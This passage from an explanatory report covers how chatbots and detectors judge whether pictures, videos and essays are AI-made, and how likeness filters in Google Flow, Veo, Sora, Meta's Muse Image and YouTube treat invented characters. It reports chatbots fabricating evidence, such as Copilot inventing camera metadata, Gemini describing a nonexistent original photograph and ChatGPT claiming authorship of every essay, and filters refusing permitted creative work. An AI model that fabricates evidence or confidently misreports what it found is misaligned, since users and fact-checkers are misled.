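All five groups contained only AI-made portraits, so a model that always answered "AI" would have scored 100% in each. According to the paper, the first group was the same set of Gemini portraits used in the earlier experiments. Gemini detected 94% of them here, but neither Gemini model scored above 80% on any Google portraits in the single-picture test. The absence of real photographs here could help explain the difference. If the earlier scores averaged real and AI-made pictures together, Gemini may have identified most of the AI-made portraits in that test while also calling many real photographs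 AI.

The visible logo had a clearer effect, since Gemini detected every portrait that had one. This helps only while the logo stays on the picture, and it does not show whether Gemini can recognise a face it has generated.

Salamon and colleagues also had one researcher check the reasons the models gave for a small set of pictures. The researcher found no invented flaws, which Salamon and colleagues take as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning. Kim and colleagues' results suggest more caution. A reason such as "the skin looks too smooth" will often seem plausible to someone looking at a portrait, but models also gave it for real photographs they had wrongly labeled as generated.

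### Newer generators and processed pictures

The portraits in both main studies came from 2025 generators. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four specialised detectors on pictures from two newer generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. These detectors are programs trained to find AI-made pictures, not chat models. All four had been more than 90% accurate on older collections, but their accuracy fell to between 57% and 83% on the new pictures.

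One of the detectors, PGC, mislabeled 80.6% of the real photographs of natural subjects as AI-generated. Natural subjects include faces, animals and scenery, while most of the collection is documents, web pages and other pictures containing text. The decline may not be entirely due to the newer generators, because Zhang and colleagues also shrank, compressed and slightly blurred every picture. When they trained their own detector on half of the collection, it scored at least 95% on natural subjects in the other half. The new pictures therefore still contained usable evidence, but the older detectors had not learned to find it.

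*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on a larger and more varied collection, with pictures from 42 generators. Its hardest part used real and AI-made pictures chosen to match closely in content and quality. Eighteen model configurations had a median AUROC of 0.625 on these pictures. After changes such as compression, blur and colour shifts, the median fell to 0.538, barely better than guessing.

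Three of these studies tested Qwen3-VL 235B, so their difficulty can be compared. In Kim and colleagues' portrait test, it was one of the best models of the June group, with a d′ of 2.42, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 under the bell-curve assumption. On the hardest pictures in REALIS, its AUROC was 0.734, and 0.562 after processing. In Tan and colleagues' test, it identified about a third of the AI pictures.

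The subject matter probably explains little of this drop, since Gushchin and colleagues found that pictures with more faces were slightly easier to classify. They also matched the real and AI-made pictures closely, which is a more likely reason. Kim and colleagues also gave the models labelled examples from the same two generators, which would have made their test easier. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in REALIS, so it is unknown how much of their lead they would keep on harder pictures.

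When Gushchin and colleagues analysed the errors of a vision-language model, every group of processing changes made it label more real pictures as AI-generated and miss fewer generated ones. Ordinary users' photographs have often been through a messaging app or a screenshot, so the false-alarm rates measured on clean portraits may be too low for the pictures people ask about.

The models in both portrait studies may have seen the FFHQ photographs during training, since the dataset has been public for years. A model that had memorized a photograph could classify it as real without checking it for flaws. Kim and colleagues' AI portraits have also been online since August 2025, and the released files show which pictures are real. The researchers acknowledge that this could have raised the models' scores. Their human participants had no comparable advantage, so a fair test of the models' lead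 would need previously unpublished photographs.

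## How public chatbots answer when asked whether something is AI-made

In late 2025, many Filipinos were looking for Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker whom prosecutors had charged in a corruption scandal over flood-control projects. Some of them asked AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, whether a viral picture that appeared to show Co in Portugal was real, and it said yes. In *AI's blind spot*, written for the news agency AFP, Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) traced the picture, which by then had over a million views, to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator.

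AFP's fact-checkers found a similar error with a picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Someone had made it with Google's Gemini, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot labelled it genuine. This is less surprising given the portrait experiments, in which chat models were no better at detecting pictures from their own maker's generator than pictures from other companies' generators.

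Fact-checkers came across both pictures because the pictures had already fooled people, so the two cases show that this error happens but not how often. Several organisations have since run larger tests on public chatbots.

### Fakes that chatbots accepted

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Its analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos illustrating false news claims. Sora adds a moving logo to its videos, so the analysts used a free online tool to make a copy of each video without the logo. They uploaded both versions to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version. An answer counted as a failure if the chatbot called the video real or declined to judge.

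| Chatbot | Failures, logo removed | Failures, logo visible | Answers admitting it can't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

NewsGuard published these results in January 2026 and did not name the models behind the chatbots. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which have successors.

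Grok's and ChatGPT's results without the logo differ by one answer, so their order isn't meaningful. Gemini beat ChatGPT by six answers out of 40, but the two questions about each video are not independent. The test also contained no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-made would have had a perfect score. The failure rates therefore can't be converted into a sensitivity (d′).

When the logo was visible, the chatbots usually cited it as evidence, so most of their success in that column came from reading it. Grok once misread the logo and attributed a video to "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist.

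OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT rarely told users this and often answered confidently instead. When asked about a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, both ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed the event or were consistent with it. The Decoder gave GPT-5.2 a Sora video that still had its signed metadata, and the chatbot replied that the file had none.

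The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports on over 1,000 scans of pictures, video and audio by more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. In one test, reporters asked ChatGPT to make a photograph of two people laughing. Many of the detectors quickly identified the picture as AI-made, but ChatGPT, which had produced it moments earlier, did not. Most of the tools also missed AI edits to real photographs.

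In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a longer trial, asking chatbots about claims it was checking, shortly before it published each article. It tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact does not report how many answers were correct, so the error rate is unknown.

Of the 33 errors it lists from before publication, 14 involved a fake or edited picture or video that at least one chatbot accepted as real. Grok accepted 13 of these. ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted four each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models, accepted one.

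In another ten errors, a chatbot assigned real footage to the wrong place or event. Grok and ChatGPT, for instance, both identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of Tel Aviv. Even a perfect AI detector would not have helped, because the footage was real.

### Real pictures that chatbots called fake

In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran the reverse of NewsGuard's test, using only real pictures. Researchers showed ten news photographs by professional photojournalists to seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT, plus Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Each chatbot called at least one photograph AI-generated, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. ChatGPT running o4-mini-high, a model OpenAI marketed as strong at visual reasoning, did worst, mislabelling six of the ten. With so few photographs,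 its true rate of false AI verdicts could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

GPT-5 wrongly judged a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza to be AI-generated. Its stated reasons were that a thorough reverse search had not found the picture in any reputable outlet and that the press would have published such a striking scene.

The reasoning is fair only if the search is thorough. A reverse image search compares the picture itself with stored pictures. Most of the chatbots instead described the photograph in words and searched for the description, which can fit many pictures, so the search can miss the right one. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high misidentified a photograph of an earthquake-damaged house in Morocco as one from wartime Ukraine, since photographs from both countries fit the description of a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling. GPT-5 found the exact picture only some of the time.

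Across 280 queries, the chatbots gave the correct place, date and photographer only 14 times. Copilot fabricated an investigation of one photograph, including camera metadata supposedly extracted from a screenshot that contained none.

In the best-documented case of 2026 in which a chatbot wrongly called a video AI-made, the chatbot's answer also rested partly on a lack of news reports. In March, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. On 15 March, Netanyahu posted a video from a café, holding up both hands to answer a claim that an earlier broadcast showed him with six fingers. When an X user asked Grok about the café video, it replied, according to NDTV, "Yes, 100% sure—it's an advanced AI deepfake". The reasons it gave were that nobody had reported such an event and that a prime minister would not chat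 about military operations in a café. The reply also mentioned a post that had described the clip as unreleased AI technology.

The evidence that the video was real is strong. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, compared the café's interior with older footage and found matching beams and shelves. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit, and a deepfake-detection company found no sign of AI in the video's sound or images. Two other researchers got mixed results, but confirmed that the date on the shop's terminal was in 2026, not 2024 as claimed. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, Reuters verified the place and date.

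Grok had made a similar mistake two days earlier, according to the Indian fact-checkers at BOOM, when it repeated the six-finger claim about the earlier broadcast even though fact-checks had already refuted it. NDTV reported that on 17 March Grok called a real video of Netanyahu with the US ambassador "satirical AI-generated content". Grok's replies on X are public, so one wrong answer can reach many people besides the user who asked.

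These examples don't show that false AI verdicts are more common than missed fakes. The New York Times found that the tools it tested did better on real pictures than on AI-made ones. Full Fact's list has only one real video that a chatbot called AI-generated before Full Fact published its correction, footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. The chatbot was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had accepted the fewest fakes, and it repeated the mistake after the correction was published. However, Full Fact mostly asks about false claims, so its trial gave chatbots few chances to reject a genuine, correctly described picture.

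### Why the results look worse than in the laboratory

In the portrait experiments of mid-2026, the best models correctly judged about nine in ten portraits. Those models were newer than the ones NewsGuard tested, so some of the improvement probably comes from better models. The conditions were also much easier, with clean, similar portraits and labelled examples to learn from.

Pictures on social media have often been screenshotted, compressed and cropped. In the REALIS tests, such processing left the typical model barely better than guessing. The Tow Center found that chatbots could label a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the reverse. Scenes also vary more than portraits. The New York Times found that detectors had more trouble with a fictional seaside port than with simpler fakes, possibly because some had been trained mainly on faces.

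Viral pictures usually come with a claim about the world, unlike the portraits used in experiments. "Is this real?" can then mean "did a camera take this?" or "did this happen?", and chatbots often answer the second question. If the claim sounds plausible, as it did with NewsGuard's arrest video, the chatbot may accept the footage as real too. With the café video, the unlikely setting and another user's description both contributed to Grok's wrong answer.

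Web search can make chatbots' answers more or less accurate. During breaking news there may be nothing reliable to find, and a chatbot can mistake that absence for evidence of a fake. Once a fact-checker has published, the same search can supply the right answer. In Full Fact's trial, every chatbot that had accepted the fake Ryanair picture corrected itself after the charity's article appeared, although none had become better at detecting AI pictures in the meantime.

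Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. The objection about old models has some merit, since Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted few fakes. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks of these claims were already online. A fair retest would need fakes that nobody has written about yet.

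OpenAI also objected to Full Fact's use of the developer channel, and said the prompts contained links to social-media posts instead of the picture and video files. A model that can't open the link would be judging only the claim. Full Fact's results are best read as a test of how chatbots respond to rumours, with image detection as one part of it.

Public products also differ in which model answers. The Decoder guessed that NewsGuard's Gemini results came from a Flash model, which Google designs to be fast and cheap. The choice of model can matter a lot, but price was a poor guide to accuracy in the portrait test. The Tow Center found that extended research modes, which let a chatbot work for longer, produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones.

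Finally, journalists tend to report failures. Suppose a chatbot correctly identifies 95% of viral fakes. It would still accept 50 out of 1,000, enough to supply many news stories about its mistakes. NewsGuard and the Tow Center avoided this problem by choosing their material in advance and counting every answer. But one used only fakes and the other only real photographs, so neither test can distinguish a chatbot that can tell the two apart from one that simply favours one answer.

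### Picture checks in late 2026

The products have changed since the early tests. On 20 November 2025, the same week as AFP's report, Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that the app would check pictures for Google's invisible watermark. In a small NewsGuard test, Gemini then correctly identified all five pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro, even though the analysts had removed the visible mark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* now tells users to upload a file and ask "Is this AI-generated?". Asking this today about the picture of Elizaldy Co would probably produce the right answer if the watermark had survived. In May 2026, OpenAI instead offered a separate web page for checking pictures.

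A chatbot can correctly identify an image as AI-made and still give a false explanation. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) used Gemini to make a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. When shown the picture in October 2026, Gemini labelled it AI-generated or edited. Its answer also described an original photograph of the two men, without Grimace, taken at a Florida golf club in March 2024. Novak could find no such photograph.

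Novak also had Grok make a version of the picture and then asked Grok about it from a different account. Grok correctly answered that the picture almost certainly came from an image generator, but it did not recognize the picture as its own. It gave Flux and Midjourney, two products from other companies, as examples.

Other recent answers were wrong or inconclusive. A fake picture from September 2026 showed Elon Musk balancing silverware on a finger at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping. Grok called it authentic, and Copilot said there was not enough evidence to decide. These are a few spot checks with no stated model versions, so they can't show how much error rates have fallen since January. But they show that public chatbots were still missing fakes and inventing histories well into the autumn.

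### Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. In an email described in NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he said he had tested each paper twice and ChatGPT said it wrote every one. According to The Washington Post, he gave the flagged essays a zero and told the whole class they would receive an "X", which meant the course was incomplete. Some students worried that they might not get their diplomas.

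One student, who had graduated that weekend, brought the instructor the Google Docs timestamps from her writing. Texas A&M University-Commerce later said that nobody had failed or been barred from graduating because of the affair. It had cleared several students, one had admitted using ChatGPT, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. The instructor eventually reversed his position, according to the local radio station KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

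ChatGPT may have been right about the student who confessed, but its answer was still worthless as evidence. If it says it wrote every essay, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, and its answer is the same whether or not the student cheated. Testing each paper twice didn't help, because a chatbot that tends to answer "yes" will usually do so both times. The instructor could have discovered this by pasting in a few essays written before ChatGPT existed.

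Later models have often leaned toward denying authorship, and GPT-5 almost never claimed a text as its own in the 2025 experiments. If the instructor had repeated his experiment with GPT-5, it might well have cleared the whole class, including the student who had used ChatGPT. That would have done less harm, but it would have been no better at showing who had used ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* calls such answers random, with no basis in fact. They aren't quite random, since both the 2023 answers and the later ones followed a consistent pattern, but a teacher should treat them as if they were. The company adds that a dedicated detector it tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. It suggests that teachers ask students to share their ChatGPT conversations, which helps show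 how a student used the tool but can't expose a student who hides having used it.

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely mistake human writing for AI text, and they can do much better than this guidance implies. But a student may have drafted an essay alone and then asked a chatbot to fix the grammar, which makes the text partly human and partly AI-generated. The instructor is also asking whether one particular chatbot wrote the text, which is harder to determine. Even models that can name the company whose model wrote a text usually get the exact model wrong.

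Chatbot makers are relying less on the chatbot's own judgment to answer this question. Current Claude models put a hidden watermark in their text, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* directs people to a separate detector to check for it. For now, the detector is open only to approved organisations, which can include educational ones. Even a positive result would not settle a case like the one in Texas. Anthropic warns that text can carry the mark when a person wrote it and Claude only proofread or translated it, and that heavy editing can remove the mark from text Claude wrote. Google's check in the Gemini app covers pictures, video and audio but not text, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's marking also concentrates on pictures and audio. A teacher who suspects that ChatGPT or Gemini wrote an essay can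 therefore still learn more from evidence of the student's drafting, such as the timestamps in the Texas case, than from asking the chatbot.

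## Likeness filters that treat invented characters as real people

The chatbots in the last section judged existing pictures. A company that runs a picture or video generator has to deal with likeness earlier, when a user asks for something that may show a real person. Companies have tried at least four kinds of rules, often together.

### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | Invented characters it refuses | Real people it misses |
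|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests that name a public figure | Those who share a public figure's name | Anyone in an uploaded picture without a name |
| Refuse faces that match a gallery of prominent people | Chance lookalikes | Everyone outside the gallery, and some people in it |
| Refuse uploads that contain any realistic person | All realistic ones | Very few |
| Accept uploads if the user declares consent | None | Anyone whose picture a dishonest user uploads |

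A name filter is the simplest kind of likeness filter because it only has to check the text of a request. Synthesia, a video company that relies partly on other companies' generators, lists real people's names among the common triggers for a refusal.

A filter that compares faces against a small gallery of celebrities produces fewer chance matches than one with a larger gallery, as the search formula showed. But it does not protect a schoolteacher whose former partner uploads her photograph, because her face is not in the gallery.

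A ban on all realistic people protects private individuals, such as a schoolteacher, as well as celebrities, and the system only has to determine whether a picture contains a person. But the ban also covers every realistic invented character, so better face recognition would not help. Accepting a user's declaration of consent lets a film-maker use an invented character, but it also lets someone use another person's photograph by lying.

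Google publishes part of how its filters work. When its video model, Veo, refuses a request on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform for developers, the error message includes a code. Google's guide to Veo lists the category behind each code, including "Celebrity", which covers photorealistic depictions of prominent people. For its image models, Google lists separate celebrity codes for prompts and finished pictures, so a picture can be blocked even if its prompt was accepted.

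### "Prominent people" in Google Flow

In the first post of the 2026 thread *Critical Bug*, a paying subscriber reported that Flow kept refusing their original characters, with a message about its policies on "generating prominent people". Renaming the characters, rewriting their descriptions and cutting the prompts to the essentials didn't help, so a name filter is an unlikely cause. About a dozen posts follow, including one about a character that Flow refused less than 24 hours after making it.

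Another user had made more than 100 videos with one character before the refusals began, and then could not continue for over a week. Something probably changed at Google, since bad luck is a poor explanation for this pattern. If Flow had been refusing the character in 3% of attempts all along, the chance of 100 successes in a row would have been only about 5%, even before counting the week of failures. The company may have loosened its matching threshold, added people to a gallery or introduced a different rule, or an updated generator may have drawn the character's face slightly differently. The subscriber who opened the thread blamed the threshold, but was guessing.

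Film-makers are likely to run into false matches more often than other users, because each new shot gives the filter a slightly different picture of the face to check. One called it "a constant battle" to create characters that Flow would accept across several shots, angles and costumes. If each shot of a character had an independent 1% chance of refusal, a 60-shot film would have a 45% chance of at least one refusal. Shots of the same character are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but one missing shot can spoil a scene.

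Several users complained that Flow refused avatars of themselves, and one wrote, "who knew I was a prominent person!" These avatars show real people, so any mistake the filter made was about who they were. Another user complained about being unable to make videos of historical figures, but Google may have intended that restriction.

Some refusals of invented characters may also have been reasonable. The film-maker who described a "constant battle" thought that Nano Banana was biased towards producing prominent people. If so, a user could accidentally create a lookalike in Nano Banana and have another tool refuse it.

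Different tools apply different checks. In *Google Veo/Vdeo may reject AI-generated images if they trigger safety filters*, NishantV TrustYoke (2026) asked on Adobe's forum why Google's Veo had refused a picture from Nano Banana Pro, another Google model. An Adobe employee replied that the picture had probably triggered a check at the video stage, and that one tool may refuse what another accepts. The only reason given in the error message was "User Guidelines", so the face in the picture may not have been the problem.

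### What the "Celebrity" code means

Developers who use Veo through Vertex AI get more specific errors than Flow users do. *Request for Allowlist*, from the makers of the video app CineMake.ai, reports frequent refusals of original characters under the two celebrity codes. One refused description, of a woman with pastel hair, bold brows, trendy streetwear and a confident smile, named no one and would fit thousands of people. Most of the refusals carried the code that Google's image models use for finished pictures. The same code appears in Google's example of Veo refusing an uploaded image, so the filter was probably reacting to a face rather than to the description.

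*Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1* reports that Veo returned this code to a company founder, refusing both his photographs and AI-made copies of him, although he had consented to their use. He may resemble a celebrity, or he may lack Google's approval to use the feature. Google's description of the category covers both prominent people and cases where "the project isn't on the allowlist for this feature". Read literally, it allows a customer without approval to receive the celebrity code when no celebrity is involved.

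It is risky to infer a false match from the error alone, because a message about celebrities or prominent people may come from a face matcher or from a broader rule with a misleading label. A better matcher would help in the first case, but in the second Google would have to change its policy or approve the customer.

### Realistic people in uploaded pictures

*So google Veo wont let me use images of realistic people* describes a British user's attempt to have Veo animate characters made in Flux, an image generator from another company. Flux can learn a character from examples and draw it again. With text prompts alone, the user complained, Veo produced a different-looking person in every shot. But Veo refused the uploaded images, with a message that the user's country did not allow pictures of photorealistic people. The user could generate a new character inside Flow but could not import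 an existing one.

A Google employee tried an upload and reported that it worked. The user suspected that the employee was in America. The refusals do seem to depend partly on location, although someone in South Africa also reported one. Google staff later defended such guardrails as necessary to comply with the law, though they did not name one, and to protect people's privacy, safety and dignity.

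A Google employee explained the rule more clearly in another exchange. In *Blocked images although they contain no human*, Basauri complained that Google's tool had refused pictures of a cartoon hen, a fountain with a lion statue and a long-haired wig because they supposedly contained humans. The employee replied that in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, the company blocked uploads with human-like features "even if no real human is in the image". Basauri answered that a headless bronze lion has no human-like features.

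The British user's Flux characters did look like people, so the system applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad for this purpose. The system seems to have made a mistake in refusing Basauri's lion, even under that rule. A more accurate detector would have allowed the lion and still refused the Flux characters.

A film-maker in the EU with a similar short-film project asked Google to exempt fictional people made with AI. The exemption would require a reliable way to tell whether a picture was made with AI. Google's watermark could not identify a character made with Flux, which is another company's model, and vision-language models too often misjudge whether a processed picture is AI-made. Even a perfect test would not show whether the picture depicted a real person.

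### Sora's block and its declaration of consent

OpenAI also restricted pictures of people in Sora's early days. The user who started the thread *Sora not allowing image with 'people'* was most annoyed that Sora refused an obviously fictional picture made by DALL-E 3, OpenAI's own image generator. "If it's so clever, why doesn't it know that?" the user asked.

Another user reported that a picture had failed on their account but worked for somebody with a Pro subscription, OpenAI's more expensive plan. If that is right, the refusal depended on the customer's permissions and not on where the picture came from. Other users disagreed about whether Pro solved the problem, so the rule remains uncertain. A graphic designer in the thread thought that declaring ownership at sign-up should have been enough, but owning a photograph doesn't mean that the person in it has agreed to appear in an AI video.

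OpenAI later let users upload pictures of people if they declared that they had the rights to the picture and the consent of everyone in it, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026). The company applied stricter safety checks to videos made from these pictures, and stricter ones still if a picture showed a child or a young-looking person. It also watermarked the videos when users shared them.

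The declaration would have solved the DALL-E user's problem, since a picture of an invented person needs no one's consent. For public figures, OpenAI instead tried to block their likenesses unless they had enrolled in a feature called characters, which let people record their own face and voice and decide who could use them. Enrolment gives much better evidence of consent than a stranger's declaration, but it can't help with an invented character because there is no person to enrol.

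Sora closed on 26 April 2026, less than five weeks after OpenAI published this description. That left little time to learn how often people made false declarations.

### The rules in late 2026

Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* now recommends a newer model, Gemini Omni Flash, as the default for developers and Veo 3.1 for particular uses. Google plans to support Veo 3.1 on its cloud platform until at least 4 May 2027.

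| Product | Status | Rule on real people |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | In use in July 2026 | Refuses "prominent people" |
| Veo 3.1 | Still available to developers | Celebrity filter, with further limits in some regions |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google's default video model for developers | No uploads of "certain recognizable people", with further limits in Europe |
| Gemini app | Available, with Omni as its video model | Users must have the rights to uploaded pictures, and can enrol an avatar of themselves |
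| Sora | Closed on 26 April 2026 | Last rule: declaration of consent, with a block on most public figures |

The British user might have more success with Omni. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* does not list a general ban on realistic adults in uploaded pictures among its limitations. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google still bars uploaded pictures of minors and the editing of uploaded videos. The restriction on "certain recognizable people" applies everywhere, but Google does not define the phrase, so a creator can't tell in advance whether a character will fall under it. For the consumer app, *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* puts the responsibility on users, who can lose their accounts for violating others' rights.

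Google makes one exception based on origin, which lets users in Europe edit videos that Omni generated but not videos they uploaded. This is sensible because Google has already checked the prompt and output of a generated video, while it may know nothing about the history of an uploaded one. The exception does not cover the Flux characters, whose history Google can't see.

Published rules do not always match what a service does. A Google employee told matstops, in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, that in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, Veo 3.1 accepts only the "allow_adult" setting, which permits videos of adults. But a developer in Sweden reported in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* that Veo had been rejecting this setting as unsupported since 22 July 2026. A software fault unrelated to any face could cause such a refusal.

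### How much the complaints prove

These reports are good evidence that generators refuse invented characters. They come from many users, several of whom copied the error message, and Google's staff confirmed that one rule applied even when no real person was involved. The reports are much weaker evidence of why any particular refusal happened.

Outsiders usually have only the user's word that a character is invented. A user called VASANTH_JANY complained of a "clear false positive" with a character that had worked many times before. The post described the character images as "strictly [choose one: fully AI-generated / my own original, custom images]", apparently because the user had pasted in a template and forgotten to choose. The complaint may still be true, but the slip shows how easy it is to claim that a character is invented, and Google could not safely lift a block based on such a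 claim.

Users can also blame the wrong filter. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a subscriber reported that from 15 July 2026 Flow accepted a portrait of a smiling woman on a white background but refused one of a smiling woman holding a notebook and an image of a farmer in a wheat field. Neither refused prompt named anyone, and the message mentioned only a possible violation of Google's policies. The generated faces might have resembled real people, but an unrelated filter or a temporary fault could also have caused the refusals. The artist who posted *FEEDBACK* had more reason to suspect a likeness filter, because the message referred to "real people's names or likenesses" and the artist had used no name.

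Complaints don't show how often the error happens, because nobody outside the company knows how many characters the filter accepted. Suppose a million people each try one invented character. A false match rate of 0.1% would affect 1,000 of them, and a rate of 10% would affect 100,000. Either group could produce a forum thread with a dozen posts.

Forums are also more likely to show false matches than missed real people. Users have a reason to complain when Flow refuses their invented characters and to keep quiet when they get a deepfake past a filter. The person in the deepfake may never find out which tool produced it. A filter that draws many complaints about false matches may therefore also miss many real people.

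Google's guide to Veo lists the filter's categories but gives no thresholds or error rates. A company could measure the errors by running its filter on a large set of invented characters made without reference images, and on photographs of real people who had agreed to take part. It would need to publish both how often the filter flags invented characters and how often it misses real people, because reducing one error tends to increase the other.

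Individual users have little chance of finding out more. In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 (Vertex AI)*, Xorax asked Google to stop blocking fully AI-made avatars as a "realistic person likeness" and was told to contact a sales representative. VASANTH_JANY received much the same answer. Synthesia, a reseller, warns customers that it may be unable to explain another provider's refusal and that its staff can't overrule one.

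### Meta's Muse Image

After Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image on 7 July 2026, it faced the opposite complaint, that it had made real people's faces too easy to use. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and include that person's likeness in a picture. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) adds that Meta turned the feature on by default for public accounts and did not notify people when others used their faces.

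The next day, Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a Hollywood talent agency, raised concerns on behalf of its clients, arguing that nobody should use a person's name, image, likeness or voice without "clear, documented consent" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). CAA wanted Meta to exclude everyone unless they opted in, according to Tubefilter (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Instagram users to opt out and explained how.

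Meta first replied that Muse Image had strong controls. It automatically excluded private accounts and users under 18, and adults with public accounts could opt out in "a couple clicks". On 10 July, Meta withdrew the feature. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, 2026) quotes the company as conceding that it had "missed the mark". *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) links the decision to days of protest from users, CAA and SAG-AFTRA.

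Meta's rule treated a public account as permission, so even perfect face recognition would not have prevented this. The user had tagged an account, so Meta usually had a good idea of whose face the picture would show. The rule also applied to accounts rather than faces, and a public account can contain pictures of the owner's friends and children. The owner's settings are no evidence that those people have agreed.

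The risk is greater in advertising, where a creator's face can look like an endorsement. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reports that Meta had also planned to offer Muse Image to advertisers through Advantage+ creative, its tool for making adverts. It is unclear whether advertisers would have been able to tag other people's accounts. If so, creators might have had to search for unwanted adverts one at a time, because the feature did not notify them.

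### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube runs this kind of search for people who sign up. It built its likeness detection tool with CAA and began opening it to creators in its Partner Program in October 2025. By May 2026, it had extended the tool to all creators aged 18 and over, though not in every country, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026). Unlike Flow's filter, the tool checks videos after they are uploaded, whichever generator made them.

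To enrol, a creator submits a government-issued ID and a short video of their face. YouTube turns the face into a template, checks each new upload against it once, and lists possible matches for the creator to review. The creator can request a video's removal or leave it online. YouTube does not grant every request, and it considers whether a video is parody or satire.

YouTube warns that the tool may flag real footage of a creator, such as short clips of their own videos on other people's channels. This is unsurprising, since the tool starts by matching faces. YouTube won't remove real footage under its privacy rules, but the creator may have a copyright claim.

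YouTube also acknowledges that the tool can miss AI-made videos of enrolled creators, and asks them to report any they find themselves. By design, the tool does not scan videos from before a creator enrolled and can't identify anyone who has not enrolled. It is less likely than a general celebrity filter to harm invented characters, because a chance match at first only adds a video to an enrolled creator's list. But the number of chance matches will grow as more creators enrol.

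Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice matching in September 2026 to improve accuracy. The effect depends on how YouTube combines face and voice matches. Suppose a stranger's face and voice each have an independent 1% chance of a false match. Requiring both to match would reduce the chance of a false match to 0.01%, but would miss a deepfake with a different voice. Accepting either would catch that deepfake, but would raise the chance of a false match to about 2%. Diab (2026) announced on 4 December, in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, that YouTube was starting to roll out a separate tool for musicians that covers AI imitations of singing voices.

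Mistakes have become more costly since August 2026, when matches could begin to lead to likeness claims. A claim can block a video completely, although it doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists the grounds on which an uploader can object:

- the person gave explicit consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
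- nobody altered the content or made it with AI
- the person named in the claim does not appear in the video

The third ground for dispute covers videos wrongly judged to be AI-made and the fourth covers false likeness matches, so YouTube treats the two questions separately. Someone whose invented character happens to resemble a creator would have to use the fourth. Labelling the video as AI-made would not help, because YouTube does not accept a label as a substitute for permission. Rijo notes that YouTube has not disclosed what share of disputes succeed or whether a person reviews every one.

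## What likeness and labelling laws say about invented people

Most likeness laws, like YouTube's likeness claims, protect only real people, not invented characters. Labelling laws depend on how the content was made, so they can apply to a character who resembles no real person.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a shoe shop in New York uses a video generator to invent a middle-aged woman, without uploading a reference image, and puts her in an online advert. A stranger then complains that the woman in the advert has her face.

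### Rights that belong to real people

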